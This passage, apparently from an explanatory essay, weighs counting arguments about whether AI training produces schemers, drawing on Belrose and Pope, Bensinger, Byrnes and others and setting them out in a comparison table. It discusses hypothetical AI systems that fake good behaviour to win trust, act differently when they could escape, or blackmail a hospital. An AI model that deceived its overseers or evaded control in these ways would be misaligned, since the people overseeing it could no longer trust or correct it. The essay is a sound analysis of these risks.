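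Even when a system contains an explicit objective, that objective may poorly predict what the system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes $N$ plans for an operation and a second network picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As with any best-of-$N$ method, the result depends on what the language model tends to propose. Raising $N$ might produce a plan in which staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect a plan for blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery, because the second network learned only to recognise features of past medical plans.

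Some commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought the essay dismissed goals too quickly. One pointed out that assuming a chess program is trying to win predicts its moves far more compactly than a list of its habits does. Others noted that people seem to have internal goals, and that job applicants and politicians often misrepresent theirs to get ahead. In the essay, Belrose and Pope also wrote that evolution and training need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. A commenter responded by citing South Korea's fertility rate of 0.78 children per woman, which illustrates how behaviour that evolution shaped in one environment can stop serving the same purpose in another.

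The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support both sides. They show that one internal change can have very broad effects, but the change seems to affect which character the model adopts, so it is not evidence of a part that stores a long-term goal. Even if goal reductionism is correct, a system could be unsafe, because a set of habits can also work badly in new situations.

### Comparing the arguments with training

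To assess a counting argument, it helps to ask what is being sampled, what condition the sample must meet, and whether the real process resembles that sampling.

| Argument | What one draws | Condition | Does training resemble it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger's random plan | A written plan, weighted by length | It achieves a superhumanly hard goal | Doubtful, since training uses human data and proceeds in steps |
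| Strict counting argument | A model, with all models equally likely | It scores well in training | Unknown, and Carlsmith has doubts |
| Hazy counting argument | Nothing precise | It scores well in training | Impossible to say without a definite draw |
| Overfitting parody | A table of answers, with all tables equally likely | It fits the training examples | No, as experiments show |
| Hubinger's and Byrnes's versions | A program, with shorter ones more likely | It fits the training data and, for Byrnes, can scheme | Partly, since networks also favour simple functions |
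| Power-seeking theorems | An arrangement of rewards | The agent acts optimally for those rewards | Nobody has shown that it does |

Bensinger says only that the vast majority of plans for whole-brain emulation are deadly, so the process that picks the plan matters. If every plan were deadly, any process that found a successful plan would find a deadly one, whether or not training resembled a random draw.

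Byrnes's version also depends heavily on the assumption that the system understands its training and can plan a long deception. Very few networks with random weights could do this. Training has to produce that ability, and the same process may also shape the system's goals, so one can't assume that the goals remain random.

### What each side still has to show

Critics can point to a long record of networks that generalise well, but mostly on inputs similar to their training data. A schemer would also generalise well on such inputs, so these tests can't distinguish it from an honest model. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood the instruction far better than a crude reward-maximiser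 would, but a schemer trying to gain people's trust would give the same answer.

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is biased towards networks that generalise as people want, or it wouldn't be economically useful. But developers also do a good deal of correction. As one commenter replied, they look at how a model goes wrong, add the kind of data they think is missing, and train it again. They can fix only the failures they notice, so their successes are weaker evidence about failures that a model conceals.

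Critics therefore need evidence from situations where a schemer and an honest model would behave differently, or from the models' internals. Belrose and Pope argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. The fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when a prompt contained certain cues weren't scheming, but their behaviour shows that this tendency isn't a reliable safeguard.

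Proponents have to show that the share of dangerous goals stays large under the distribution that training produces. They also need to count only dangerous goals. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but it wouldn't disempower humanity. Even a correct count of every high-scoring setting of the weights wouldn't be enough, because training may favour atypical settings, as fast algorithms do in the perceptron.

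Suppose schemers made up 99.9 per cent of the high-scoring settings. If training favoured each of the other settings by a factor of ten, 99 per cent of trained models would still be schemers. If it favoured them by a factor of a million, only about one in a thousand would be a schemer. Nobody has measured the share or the factor for a language model.
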